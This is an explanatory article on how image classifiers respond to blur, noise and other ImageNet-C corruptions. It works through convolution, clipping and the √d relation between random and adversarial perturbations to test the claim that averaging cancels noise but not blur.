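# Image classifiers under blur and other structured corruptions compared with random noise

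## How image classifiers work and what counts as a corruption

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "Persian cat" or "toy poodle". Engineers mostly train these networks on clear photographs. Everyday photographs are often worse because the lens is out of focus, the light is poor, there is fog, or software has compressed the file to save space. Accuracy drops on such pictures, often when the damage is still too mild to trouble a person. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) reports that the average accuracy of four leading networks of the time fell below 20% on photographs with heavy random noise, although people could still recognise the objects easily.

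There is a plausible common explanation for why some kinds of image damage harm classifiers more than others, but the evidence for it is mixed. According to this explanation, random noise pushes some pixels up and others down, so its effects should cancel when a network adds up evidence from thousands of pixels and internal elements. Blur, especially the streaky blur from a moving camera, changes the picture systematically, so its effects should accumulate. Judging this explanation requires some knowledge of what happens inside the network.

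### From pixels to a class

To a computer, an image is an array of numbers. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small test images, are 32 × 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so each picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A 200 × 200 colour picture has 120,000. Blur, noise and fog affect a network by changing some of these numbers. The corruption difference, δ, is the corrupted array minus the clean one.

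The basic element of the network is the hidden unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function φ:

h = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The most familiar choice of φ is the rectifier, or ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit that covers three neighbouring pixels with weights 1, 0 and −1 and no bias has a sum of 0 on a flat grey patch with values 120, 120, 120. If the pixels go from bright to dark, with values 200, 120, 40, the sum is 160 and the ReLU outputs 160. If they go from dark to bright, the sum is −160 and the ReLU outputs 0. The unit therefore detects bright-to-dark edges but not dark-to-bright ones. Because the ReLU cuts off everything below zero, the unit responds unequally to upward and downward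 changes, which will matter for any claim that they cancel.

A unit connected to every value in a large image would need a huge number of weights. Convolutional networks avoid this with small filters. A filter covering 5 × 5 pixels and three colours has only 75 weights and a bias. The network slides it across the image and uses the same weights to compute a sum at each position. On a 32 × 32 image, this produces a 28 × 28 grid of responses, called an activation map. A convolutional layer applies many filters and stacks their maps. In AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, the first layer has 290,400 hidden units but only 96 filters, so it makes far fewer different measurements than the number of units suggests. According to the Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, that layer would have needed about 105.7 million parameters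 if every unit had separate weights, compared with 34,944 with sharing.

Later layers apply filters to the activation maps of earlier ones, so each of their units depends on a wider area of the original picture. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers with the correct labels and adjusts all the weights step by step to reduce the errors. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) shows that first-layer filters often end up detecting edges at various angles and contrasting colours. Deeper filters tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

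Between convolutions, many networks shrink the maps by pooling, which replaces each small block of responses with a single number. *Training CNNs and CNN Architectures* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) compares the two usual methods, max pooling and average pooling, on the same grid. From a block with the values 1, 1, 5 and 6, max pooling keeps the highest value, 6, and average pooling keeps the mean, 3.25. Max pooling keeps the highest response even if noise has pushed it up.

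Many convolutional networks also contain batch normalisation, a step that Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to make training faster. They placed it just before the nonlinear function, where it takes a weighted sum x and returns

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that feature, ε is a tiny constant for numerical stability, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. All positions in one activation map share the same μ and σ². During training, the layer computes both from each small batch of images. Afterwards, it normally keeps them fixed at values estimated from the training data, so a network trained on clean photographs rescales a blurred or noisy image using the statistics of clean ones, even if the image's own statistics differ.

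The last layer turns the features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. A function called softmax usually converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, which doesn't change their order. Because only the top class matters, a corruption can shift the scores somewhat without changing the answer. If "cat" scores 9 and "dog" scores 6, a corruption that lowers the "cat" score by two leaves the answer unchanged, but one that lowers it by four makes the answer wrong. The inputs at which the top class changes form the decision boundary. A regressor, a network that outputs a number such as a distance or an angle, lacks this tolerance because any shift in its output, however small, is an error.

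Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and according to Li and colleagues transformers have since taken over. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches and feed them to a transformer like the words of a sentence. An operation called self-attention combines information from all the patches at once, however far apart they are. Much of the arithmetic still consists of weighted sums and nonlinear functions. But convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about images, such as the importance of neighbouring pixels, and this design has far fewer, so the network has to learn most spatial relations from data.

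### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A corruption is a degradation of an image that nobody chose in order to fool the network. The usual grouping of corruptions into four families comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to a standard set of test photographs.

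| Family | Corruptions in ImageNet-C | An everyday cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Taking a picture in low light |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Moving the camera during the exposure |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Driving through fog |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Saving a file with strong compression |

In practice, reducing motion blur often means accepting more noise. Motion blur typically comes from an unsteady camera or an object that moves during the exposure, according to *Effects of Degradations on Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2018), so a shorter exposure reduces it. But short exposures and dim light both increase noise, according to *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024), a benchmark for networks that estimate movement between video frames. Someone setting up a camera on a vehicle at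 dusk therefore has to accept some blur or some noise, and needs to know which the classifier tolerates better.

These families are conventions, and researchers group corruptions differently. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) has a separate geometric family, which includes the elastic distortion that ImageNet-C counts as digital. It also classes spatter, random blotches that hide parts of the picture, as noise, although a blotch covers many adjacent pixels and so has little in common with independent random changes to single pixels. The averaging argument depends on a different division, between zero-mean noise, whose random changes average to zero at every pixel over repeated draws, and structured corruptions such as blur and fog, whose changes depend on the picture's content or are correlated across pixels. Directional blur averages pixels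 along one line, which simplifies real camera shake. As *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) points out, real shake usually follows an arbitrary path in two dimensions.

An adversarial perturbation is something else: a change that someone computes to make a particular network fail, usually small enough that people do not notice it. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast into two formulas. For a classifier f, an image x with correct label y, and a collection C of corruptions c, corruption robustness is an average,

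E over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y ),

that is, the share of correct answers over the corruptions one expects to meet, weighted by how often they occur. Adversarial robustness is a minimum,

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y ),

the accuracy that remains under the worst change of size less than b. The difference lies in how the change comes about, and its appearance settles nothing. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack that tunes natural-looking motion blur until the network gives a wrong answer, and blur of that kind is an adversarial perturbation.

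Networks withstand random changes far better than adversarial ones, which are aimed at changing the label. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows mathematically that if an image has d numbers and the decision boundary is not too strongly curved, a change in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the shortest adversarial one to reach the boundary. For a typical colour input of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. The gap arises because a random direction in a space with so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so nearly all of the noise runs alongside the boundary and very little runs towards it. In experiments, *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) likewise found that random changes altered a label only after many attempts, and at a much larger size than the smallest adversarial change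 to the same image.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples and ordinary mistakes on noisy images are two signs of one phenomenon. To see how they can be connected, suppose that the decision boundary is flat and that independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at each pixel carries an image across it in 1% of draws. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. That part also has standard deviation σ, so the boundary is about 2.3σ away. For a 224×224 colour image, the whole noise vector is about 388σ long. An attacker who aims straight at the boundary can therefore use a change more than 150 times shorter than the noise, and even a small error rate under noise implies that such a change exists.

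### The averaging argument

The explanation from averaging has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Noise has zero mean and blur does not. Over repeated draws, the changes that noise makes to a pixel balance out, while blur changes the same picture in the same way every time.
2. A network averages over many pixels and many hidden units, and this cancels zero-mean changes.
3. The averaging does not cancel the changes that blur makes.
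4. Therefore blur harms networks more than zero-mean noise does.

Premise 1 depends on what one averages over. A blur that preserves a picture's overall brightness also makes pixel changes that sum to roughly zero across that picture.

Premise 2 has some basis in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which observes that noise with zero mean and zero covariance has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, such as a hidden unit's weights. But an expectation is an average over many draws, and a network normally gets one noisy picture at a time. For that picture, the weighted sum of the noise is usually small compared with what an aimed change of the same length would produce, but it is seldom zero. The sum then passes through ReLUs and perhaps max pooling, neither of which is an average. The √d result compares random changes with worst-case ones, so it does not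 cover an ordinary blur, whose δ is neither random nor worst-case.

Dodge and Karam examined how one network, VGG-16, responded to clean, noisy and blurred versions of a single photograph of a Persian cat. Noise set off many responses in the first convolutional layer. The responses in the last convolutional layer were less noisy but still very different from those to the clean image. Blur hardly changed the first layer's responses but changed the last layer's considerably. One photograph and one old network are limited evidence, but the noise result is a problem for premise 2 because a large change remained after the graininess had faded.

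The conclusion also doesn't follow from premises 1 to 3. The word "more" requires a way to match an amount of blur with an amount of noise, because a faint blur will do less harm than noise heavy enough to hide the picture, and the premises don't provide one. The conclusion could also be true for a reason unrelated to averaging. Blur removes fine texture, which Dodge and Karam suggested their networks might need to tell classes apart, and a network cannot recover the lost texture by averaging.

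The sections below test the premises in order. Whether or not they hold, the conclusion is an empirical question, and recent measurements are mixed. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the small vision transformer DeiT-S is less accurate under motion blur than under Gaussian noise at severities 1 to 3, but far more accurate at severity 5 (37.3% against 16.1%). In models that answer questions about pictures, *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that blur did the most damage to answers that were right on the clean image.

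## What distinguishes zero-mean noise from directional blur

To test the first premise, that noise has zero mean and blur does not, we need exact formulas for both and a description of what the camera or benchmark software does to the pixel values afterwards. From here on, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the usual 0-to-255 scale divided by 255.

### The two formulas

Let x be the clean image and xᵢ one of its values. Additive noise turns x into

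x + ε,

where ε is an array of random numbers of the same size. In symbols, the noise is zero-mean if E[εᵢ | x] = 0 for every i. The corruption difference δ is ε itself, so it changes with every draw. The definition does not require the noise to be independent from pixel to pixel, or equally strong everywhere.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Along one row of the image, it gives

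(k∗x)ᵢ = Σⱼ kⱼ xᵢ₋ⱼ, with every kⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ kⱼ = 1.

The corruption difference for blur is δ = k∗x − x, where x is the image, k is the blur kernel, and ∗ is convolution, the sliding weighted sum that convolutional layers also use. The image and the kernel determine δ exactly.

According to *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, blur arises because sensor pixels average light from overlapping parts of the scene. For an out-of-focus lens, the blur kernel has the shape of the aperture, typically a disk. For motion, it traces the path of the camera or object during the exposure. Steady motion in a straight line gives a line of equal weights, so a four-pixel horizontal blur has the kernel ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼. Using one kernel for the whole picture is a simplification, since the kernel can vary across a real photograph with the distance of objects or the rotation of the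 camera.

A length and an angle are enough to describe a straight blur, but the pixel grid limits the choice of angles. Varela, Boucheron and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Motion Blur Kernel Parameters Using Regression Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out which combinations exist. A line two pixels long can only be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and a line must be about 70 pixels long for each whole-degree angle to have its own kernel. The direction of a blur in a 32 × 32 test image is therefore always somewhat approximate.

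### Two meanings of "zero-mean"

With zero-mean noise, the average change to each pixel over repeated draws is zero. A fixed blur kernel changes a given image by the same δ every time, so the average change is δ, which is zero only at pixels the blur leaves unchanged.

Over the pixels of one image, the changes that blur makes sum to zero as well, because it spreads each pixel's brightness over the neighbourhood in shares that add up to one:

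Σᵢ (k∗x)ᵢ = Σⱼ kⱼ Σᵢ xᵢ₋ⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢ.

Blur preserves an image's average pixel value exactly if the image wraps around at its edges. At real borders, the software has to fill in the missing neighbouring pixels, which causes a small error. Noise changes the average slightly more than blur does. A single draw of independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.38 typically shifts the average of a 224 × 224 colour image by about 0.38/√d ≈ 0.001, where d is the number of values in the image. A network that only averaged all its pixels would therefore cope with blur at least as well as with noise.

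Blur moves each pixel toward the brightness of its surroundings, so its δ subtracts part of the image's own pattern. With wrap-around edges, this δ can never correlate positively with the clean image, whatever the kernel. Zero-mean noise has no tendency to subtract the image's pattern. This difference matters when a hidden unit gives different pixels different weights.

Once a photograph is taken, its perturbation δ is fixed, whether the photograph is noisy or blurred. The clean image and the kernel determine the δ of a blurred photograph, but knowing the clean image doesn't help predict whether noise raises or lowers a given pixel's value.

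### Three kinds of noise, and clipping

Cohen and Gilmore (2026) write out the three noise corruptions of ImageNet-C in *ConwayNet*, a study of a network design that resists pixel noise. Each corruption acts on every value independently, with a strength c.

| Noise | New value | Average over draws, before clipping | c at severities 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | x + ε, with ε normal, mean 0, standard deviation c | x | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
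| Shot | K/c, with K a Poisson count of mean cx | x | 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 |
| Impulse | 0 with probability c/2, 1 with probability c/2, otherwise x | x + c(½ − x) | 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 |

Shot noise arises because light arrives as discrete photons. For a pixel of brightness x, cx acts as the expected number of photons, so a small c means dim light and strong noise. The noise has variance x/c, so it is stronger in bright pixels and leaves black pixels unchanged. Its strength depends on the picture's content, but its average change does not, so zero-mean noise and structured corruption are not cleanly separated.

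Benchmarks classify impulse noise as noise, but it has zero mean only at mid-grey, so the zero-mean premise does not cover it. If a pixel of value x is corrupted with probability c, its average value becomes x + c(½ − x), or (1 − c)x + c/2. The average image is therefore a lower-contrast copy of the original. At severity 5, black pixels average 0.135 and white pixels 0.865.

Clipping causes a similar shift in the other two. As *Noisier2Noise* (2019) explains, real pixel values have limits because incoming light cannot be negative, sensors saturate and common file formats store 8-bit numbers. Software therefore moves any value below 0 up to 0 and any value above 1 down to 1. Plötz and Roth (2017), in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, write the observed value as

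min(max(y + ε, 0), 1),

where y is the true brightness, and point out that its average no longer equals y.

When Gaussian noise is added to a black pixel, clipping sets the negative half of the draws to zero and leaves the positive half unchanged, which raises the pixel's average to about σ/√(2π), or 0.4σ. At severity 5, where σ = 0.38, a black pixel averages 0.15, nearly 39 steps on the 255-step scale, and a white pixel averages 0.85. The average for mid-grey does not shift, because clipping affects both sides equally. A dark grey of 0.2 falls below zero in about 30% of draws and averages 0.27. Shot noise shifts only the bright end. At severity 5, white averages about 0.78 while black stays at 0, so the picture as a whole gets darker.

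Clipping also makes the noise look weaker than it is. *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (2026), which models camera noise and film grain, reports that the measured strength falls 29% short of the true σ at the boundary, where a pixel is fully black or white. Clipping there cancels half the draws, which halves the mean squared change and so multiplies the measured strength by √½, or about 0.71. The average shift makes up 1/π, or about a third, of the remaining mean squared change, so that share of the effect of "zero-mean" Gaussian noise is systematic.

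The effect of clipping depends on the image. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) notes that pixel values in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, cluster near 0 and 1, so clipping shifts nearly every pixel. Clipping has little effect on a photograph made up of middle tones. The shift is also modest compared with a deliberate loss of contrast. Gaussian noise at severity 5 leaves about 70% of the average difference between black and white, while the mildest contrast corruption in YAMLE, a software library with an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, leaves 40%.

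Clipping also causes problems in research on camera noise. Researchers can obtain a clean reference picture by averaging many noisy shots of a still scene, but Plötz and Roth observe that earlier work using this method did not account for the shift from clipping. Averaging more shots does not remove this shift.

*Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) models sensor noise as the sum of shot noise, noise from reading out the sensor, stripes, and rounding error. The stripes arise because all pixels in a row share one random draw. This row noise has zero mean over draws but is correlated across pixels, so it is both zero-mean noise and a structured corruption. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the zero-mean assumption holds in normal light but breaks down in very dim scenes. In those scenes, the camera's record of which sensor value counts as black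 can be slightly off, and every pixel shares the error. Brightening the picture 100 or 200 times turns that small offset into a visible colour cast. The offset may average out over many photographs, but it does not average out within a single one.

### Fog, brightness, frosted glass and random directions

Several corruptions are random without being zero-mean, and for these it helps to split the corruption difference in two:

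δ = E[δ | x] + (δ − E[δ | x]).

The systematic part of the change δ is E[δ | x], its average for a given image x. The remainder, δ − E[δ | x], has zero mean by construction. Unclipped Gaussian noise has only the remainder, and blur with a fixed kernel has only the systematic part.

Brightness is the simplest case. The YAMLE code adds a constant to the brightness of every pixel and then clips the result. For large images, the constant is 0.1 at severity 1 and 0.5 at severity 5. The change is not random and has the same sign everywhere, so it does not average to zero over repeated draws or over the pixels of an image. Unlike blur, which preserves average brightness but changes the pattern, this corruption raises the average and, apart from clipping, leaves the pattern of a grey image intact.

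Fog is random. Hendrycks and Dietterich generate a separate cloud for each image, and in the YAMLE version the cloud is a smooth random map p with values between 0 and 1. If the brightest value in the picture is 1, the result is

(x + cp) / (1 + c),

with c = 1.5 at severity 1 and c = 3 at severity 5. The clean picture then contributes 40% of the result at severity 1 and only 25% at severity 5. Averaging over many clouds would smooth the fog into an even haze, but the contrast would stay at 25%. Fog therefore has a large systematic part, and its random part consists of broad patches that cover many neighbouring pixels.

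Frosted-glass blur looks even more like noise. The code blurs the image slightly, randomly swaps pixels with others nearby, and blurs it again. At severity 5, it makes two rounds of swaps, which reach up to four pixels in each direction. In a single draw, a pixel may become brighter or darker depending on which neighbour it receives. Averaged over many draws, the result is a blurred image, because each pixel takes the average of the values around it. The corruption is therefore roughly a blur plus zero-mean fluctuations, although the fluctuations get their values from the image itself.

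Then there is motion blur in an unknown direction. Mu and Gilmer blur each digit along a random line, and YAMLE draws the angle between −45° and 45°. One might expect a random direction to give zero mean, as a random sign would. It doesn't, because averaging over directions gives

E[δ | x] = k̄∗x − x,

where k̄ is the average of all the kernels. That average also has non-negative weights that sum to one, so it is itself a blur kernel, fan-shaped instead of straight. A single white pixel on black shows why nothing cancels. A blur with nine equal weights reduces it to 1/9 whichever way the line points, and no direction makes it brighter. For zero mean, the mixture would have to include kernels that sharpen the image, and camera movement does not produce those.

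### A striped image

For example, suppose an image has vertical stripes, with every row repeating the pixel values 1, 1, 0, 0. Any four neighbouring pixels in a row contain two ones and two zeros, so a four-pixel horizontal blur turns the whole image into a uniform 0.5. White pixels change by −0.5 and black ones by +0.5, so the average change over the image is zero and the root-mean-square (RMS) change is 0.5.

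If the same kernel is vertical, each pixel averages four identical values from its own column, so the image does not change. A benchmark would give two blurs of equal length the same severity, even though one can destroy an image that the other leaves intact.

Natural photographs contain edges in all directions, so the direction of blur matters much less on average. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* tested VGG-16 on ImageNet test photographs with eight-pixel blurs. The right class was among the model's five best guesses for 83.3% of photographs with horizontal blur and 82.5% with vertical blur, at the same image scale. These averages can still hide large differences between individual pictures.

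Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 also has an RMS change of 0.5 before clipping. This is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, where the standard deviation goes up to 0.38. The pixel values of the clean striped image have a variance of 0.25. The horizontal blur lowers this to 0, while the noise raises it to 0.5 on average because its own variance adds to that of the image.

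Clipping makes it harder to match blur and noise by RMS change, because the network receives the clipped image. Every pixel in the striped image is already at its minimum or maximum value, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 produces an RMS change of only 0.34 after clipping. An RMS change of 0.5 after clipping would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.96. A claim that blur does more harm than noise "of the same size" could therefore refer to noise matched either before or after clipping.

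### What blur erases, and why it is hard to undo

The horizontal blur produces the same uniform grey from many different pictures, including stripes that start with black (0, 0, 1, 1), thin stripes (1, 0, 1, 0), and a plain grey sheet. No classifier, whatever its size or training, can do better than guess which of these blurred pictures were striped and which were plain, because its inputs are identical.

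Unclipped Gaussian noise never makes two different pictures identical in this way, and a pattern that covers many pixels often survives noise. In a striped image with 100 rows, averaging each column reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.05, while the stripes still differ by 1. This works only because the pattern repeats down the column. Noise can still destroy information by hiding a detail that occupies a single pixel, and impulse noise at severity 5 overwrites 27% of the values.

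Blur doesn't always erase stripes. If the pixel values across the stripes repeat as 1, 1, 0, 0, a three-pixel horizontal blur turns them into 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3, which is fainter but intact. A five-pixel blur gives 2/5, 2/5, 3/5, 3/5, which is fainter still and swaps light and dark. A pattern vanishes completely only for certain combinations of blur kernel and spatial frequency.

Someone who knows the kernel can write down one equation per pixel and try to solve for the sharp image. For the four-pixel blur this fails because the equations have infinitely many solutions. Where there is only one solution, the difficulty is noise. Varela and colleagues use the standard model of a blurred photograph,

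blurred image = k∗(sharp image) + N,

in which N is noise that arrives after the blur. To restore the three-pixel case one has to stretch the contrast by a factor of 3, which also triples the noise, so that a standard deviation of 0.02 becomes 0.06. That is tolerable. But if a blur has weakened some pattern to a hundredth of its contrast, restoring it turns the same noise into a standard deviation of 2, twice the full range from black to white. Even in a picture free of camera noise, rounding to 8 bits leaves errors of up to 0.002, which grow to 0.2. Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed when it has several solutions or when tiny errors in the data change the solution drastically, and removing blur can suffer from both.

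Finding the kernel is often the easier part, at least for artificial blur along a straight line. Varela and colleagues trained a network to estimate the blur's length and angle from the blurred picture alone. Even with considerable noise, its estimates of both had a coefficient of determination of at least 0.89, where 1 is perfect. For most test pictures, deblurring with the estimated kernel left at most 1.25 times as much error as deblurring with the true one, so a better estimate could have removed only a small part of the error.

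Blur erases detail, but this does not explain most of the harm it does to classifiers. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, VGG-16's five best guesses included the right class for 91% of sharp photographs but only 61% under strong defocus blur. After further training on a mix of sharp and blurred pictures, the network reached 87% on the same blurred photographs. The information needed for those answers must have survived the blur, so erased detail can account for at most about 4 of the 30 lost percentage points. Deblurring the pictures before giving them to the original network worked less well than this extra training, even with a known blur kernel and one of the best deblurring methods of the time.

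## How a single weighted sum responds to noise and to blur

The second premise of the averaging argument is that a network cancels zero-mean changes by averaging over many pixels and many hidden units. Each hidden unit averages over pixels in its weighted sum, and averaging across hidden units is a separate step.

### Cancellation over pixels

If a corruption changes an image by δ, a hidden unit with weights w changes its sum by

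w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d,

where d is the number of pixel values. Suppose that δ is independent zero-mean noise with standard deviation σ at every pixel. Each term then has variance σ²wᵢ², and the variances of independent terms add up, so the change in the sum has mean zero and standard deviation

σ√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²) = σ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The positive and negative terms cancel in part, but a remainder of about σ‖w‖ is left over in a typical draw.

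The noise vector has a length of about σ√d. A change of the same length but proportional to w moves the sum by σ√d‖w‖, about √d times as far as the noise typically does, because none of it cancels. For any change δ of this length, the shift in the sum depends on the angle θ between δ and w, because w·δ = ‖w‖‖δ‖cos θ. For independent noise, cos θ is typically about 1/√d in size, whatever the weights are.

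The striped image from before, cut to 8 × 8, has 64 pixels. A unit with weight +1 on every bright pixel and −1 on every dark one has a sum of 32 on the clean image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel changes the sum by about 0.5 × √64 = 4. The four-pixel horizontal blur turns every pixel into 0.5, so the 32 positive and 32 negative terms cancel and the sum falls to 0. The same blur applied vertically leaves the sum at 32.

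The horizontal blur and the noise change the pixels by the same root-mean-square amount, but the blur moves the sum √64 = 8 times as far as the noise typically does. The blur is the most damaging change of its length because δ is exactly −0.5w. Noise would move the sum as far only in a draw eight standard deviations from the mean, which happens less than once in 10¹⁵ draws.

This example is the most favorable case for the averaging argument, and the result depends on the choice of weights. A unit with weight +1 on all 64 pixels also has a clean sum of 32, but horizontal blur doesn't change that sum, while noise still moves it by about 4.

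Clipping weakens the example further by raising the average black pixel to about 0.2 and lowering the average white one to about 0.8. The stripe filter's average response drops from 32 to about 19.5, with a random spread of only about 2.2. Most of the damage is therefore systematic, even though the noise has zero mean before clipping, and averaging over pixels does not remove it.

The rule σ‖w‖ also requires noise with a finite variance. Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023), in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, study noise with rare but enormous spikes, which faulty sensors and transmission channels can produce. Most of the distributions they use have infinite variance until clipping makes it finite. One of them is the Cauchy distribution. Without clipping, it makes the stripe filter's sum spread 64 times as widely as the noise at a single pixel, so none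 of the noise cancels when the pixels are added.

Logistic regression classifies with one weighted sum and a threshold. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25, with the sign of each change aligned with the sign of the pixel's weight, raised the error rate to 99%. Random signs seldom come close to that pattern. In the same paper, a larger network trained on images with random changes of fixed size still misclassified 86.2% of images with aligned changes, compared with 17.9% after training on aligned changes.

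### The √d result for whole networks

Near a given image, a network's decision boundary may be almost flat, in which case the network behaves there like a single weighted sum. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) established the factor √d for linear classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers* extended it to nonlinear ones.

Let r* be the shortest change that alters the classifier's answer for an image, so that ‖r*‖ is the distance to the decision boundary. If we choose a direction uniformly at random and move both ways along it until the answer changes, the distance moved is ‖r*‖/|cos θ| for a flat boundary, where θ is the angle between that direction and r*. Since |cos θ| is usually around 1/√d, this distance is of order √d‖r*‖. It varies widely, with half of all directions requiring more than about 1.5√d‖r*‖ and one in ten more than about 8√d‖r*‖.

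The factor √d is about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image, but only about 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 28 for a 28 × 28 grey one.

*Robustness of classifiers* also covers a "semi-random" case, in which m directions are picked at random and an attacker looks for the shortest damaging change that combines them. Its length is about √(d/m)‖r*‖, because m random directions out of d capture on average a share m/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. Even with only 1% of the dimensions, the shortest damaging change is only ten times as long as r*. With ten random directions in a 224 × 224 colour image, it is about 123 times as long, compared with roughly 388 times for one direction.

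For a curved boundary, the proof needs a limit on the curvature. To measure curvature at a point on the boundary between two classes, one finds the largest ball that touches the point and lies entirely on one side, does the same for the other side, and keeps the smaller radius. The curvature κ of the boundary is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on it. A flat boundary has κ = 0. The theorem requires, for every class whose boundary is reasonably close to the image, that

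κ‖r‖ ≤ (0.2/ζ)(m/d),

where ‖r‖ is the distance to that boundary and ζ is a constant of at least 1. Corners where three classes meet may be as sharp as they like.

This condition is strict for a single random direction. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the radius of the balls must be at least 750,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* does not measure κ, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Instead, it plots flat slices through the boundaries of three classifiers, where the boundaries curve very little except at corners. A curvature estimate from such slices satisfied the condition for m = d/1000, which is still about 150 directions for an image of that size.

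For 1,000 images per network, the main experiment measured the length of the shortest damaging change within a random set of directions and divided it by the theoretical value √(d/m)‖r*‖. A ratio of 1 means the measurement matches the theory exactly.

| Network and images | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
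| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The agreement is very close, but these tests cover the semi-random case. Even at m = d/100, the attacker could combine about 1,500 directions in a 224 × 224 colour image. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, tested purely random changes on VGG-19. For 200 ImageNet photographs, they searched for the noise level at which 1.5% of draws changed the model's answer, and the √d estimate predicted that level well.

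In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) confirmed the semi-random rule on a larger scale. They attacked ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, restricting the attack to random sets of directions. For changes of length ε, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε√(m/d).

### Why ordinary noise still reaches the boundary

The factor √d does not make large images nearly immune to noise, because the total length of noise with a fixed strength σ per pixel also grows with the image, to about σ√d. Only about 1/√d of that length points towards or away from the boundary, so the noise moves the image by about σ in that direction, however many pixels there are.

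Ford and colleagues turned this into a formula. If the boundary is flat and noise with standard deviation σ causes errors in a share μ of draws, the distance to the nearest error is

−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. At an error rate of 1%, this gives the 2.3σ of the earlier example, whatever the value of d. In an image with only three values, a typical noisy copy is about 1.7σ from the clean image, so the nearest error would be farther away than the copy. In large images it is the other way round.

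They then checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ that produced 1% errors, used an adversarial attack to search for the nearest error, and compared its distance with σ. For most images, the result was close to what the formula gives for a flat boundary. For example, when noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, the network classified it as a "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to that boundary, and the attack found an image classified as a poodle at 0.189. One exception was an MNIST network trained to resist small adversarial changes. It did resist them better, but it was no better under noise because its boundary was far from flat.

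A related result holds for any network. If Gaussian noise causes errors in a share μ of draws, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives the smallest possible share of draws within a given distance of a region of known probability. The result applies to distances from the noisy copies, not from the clean image.

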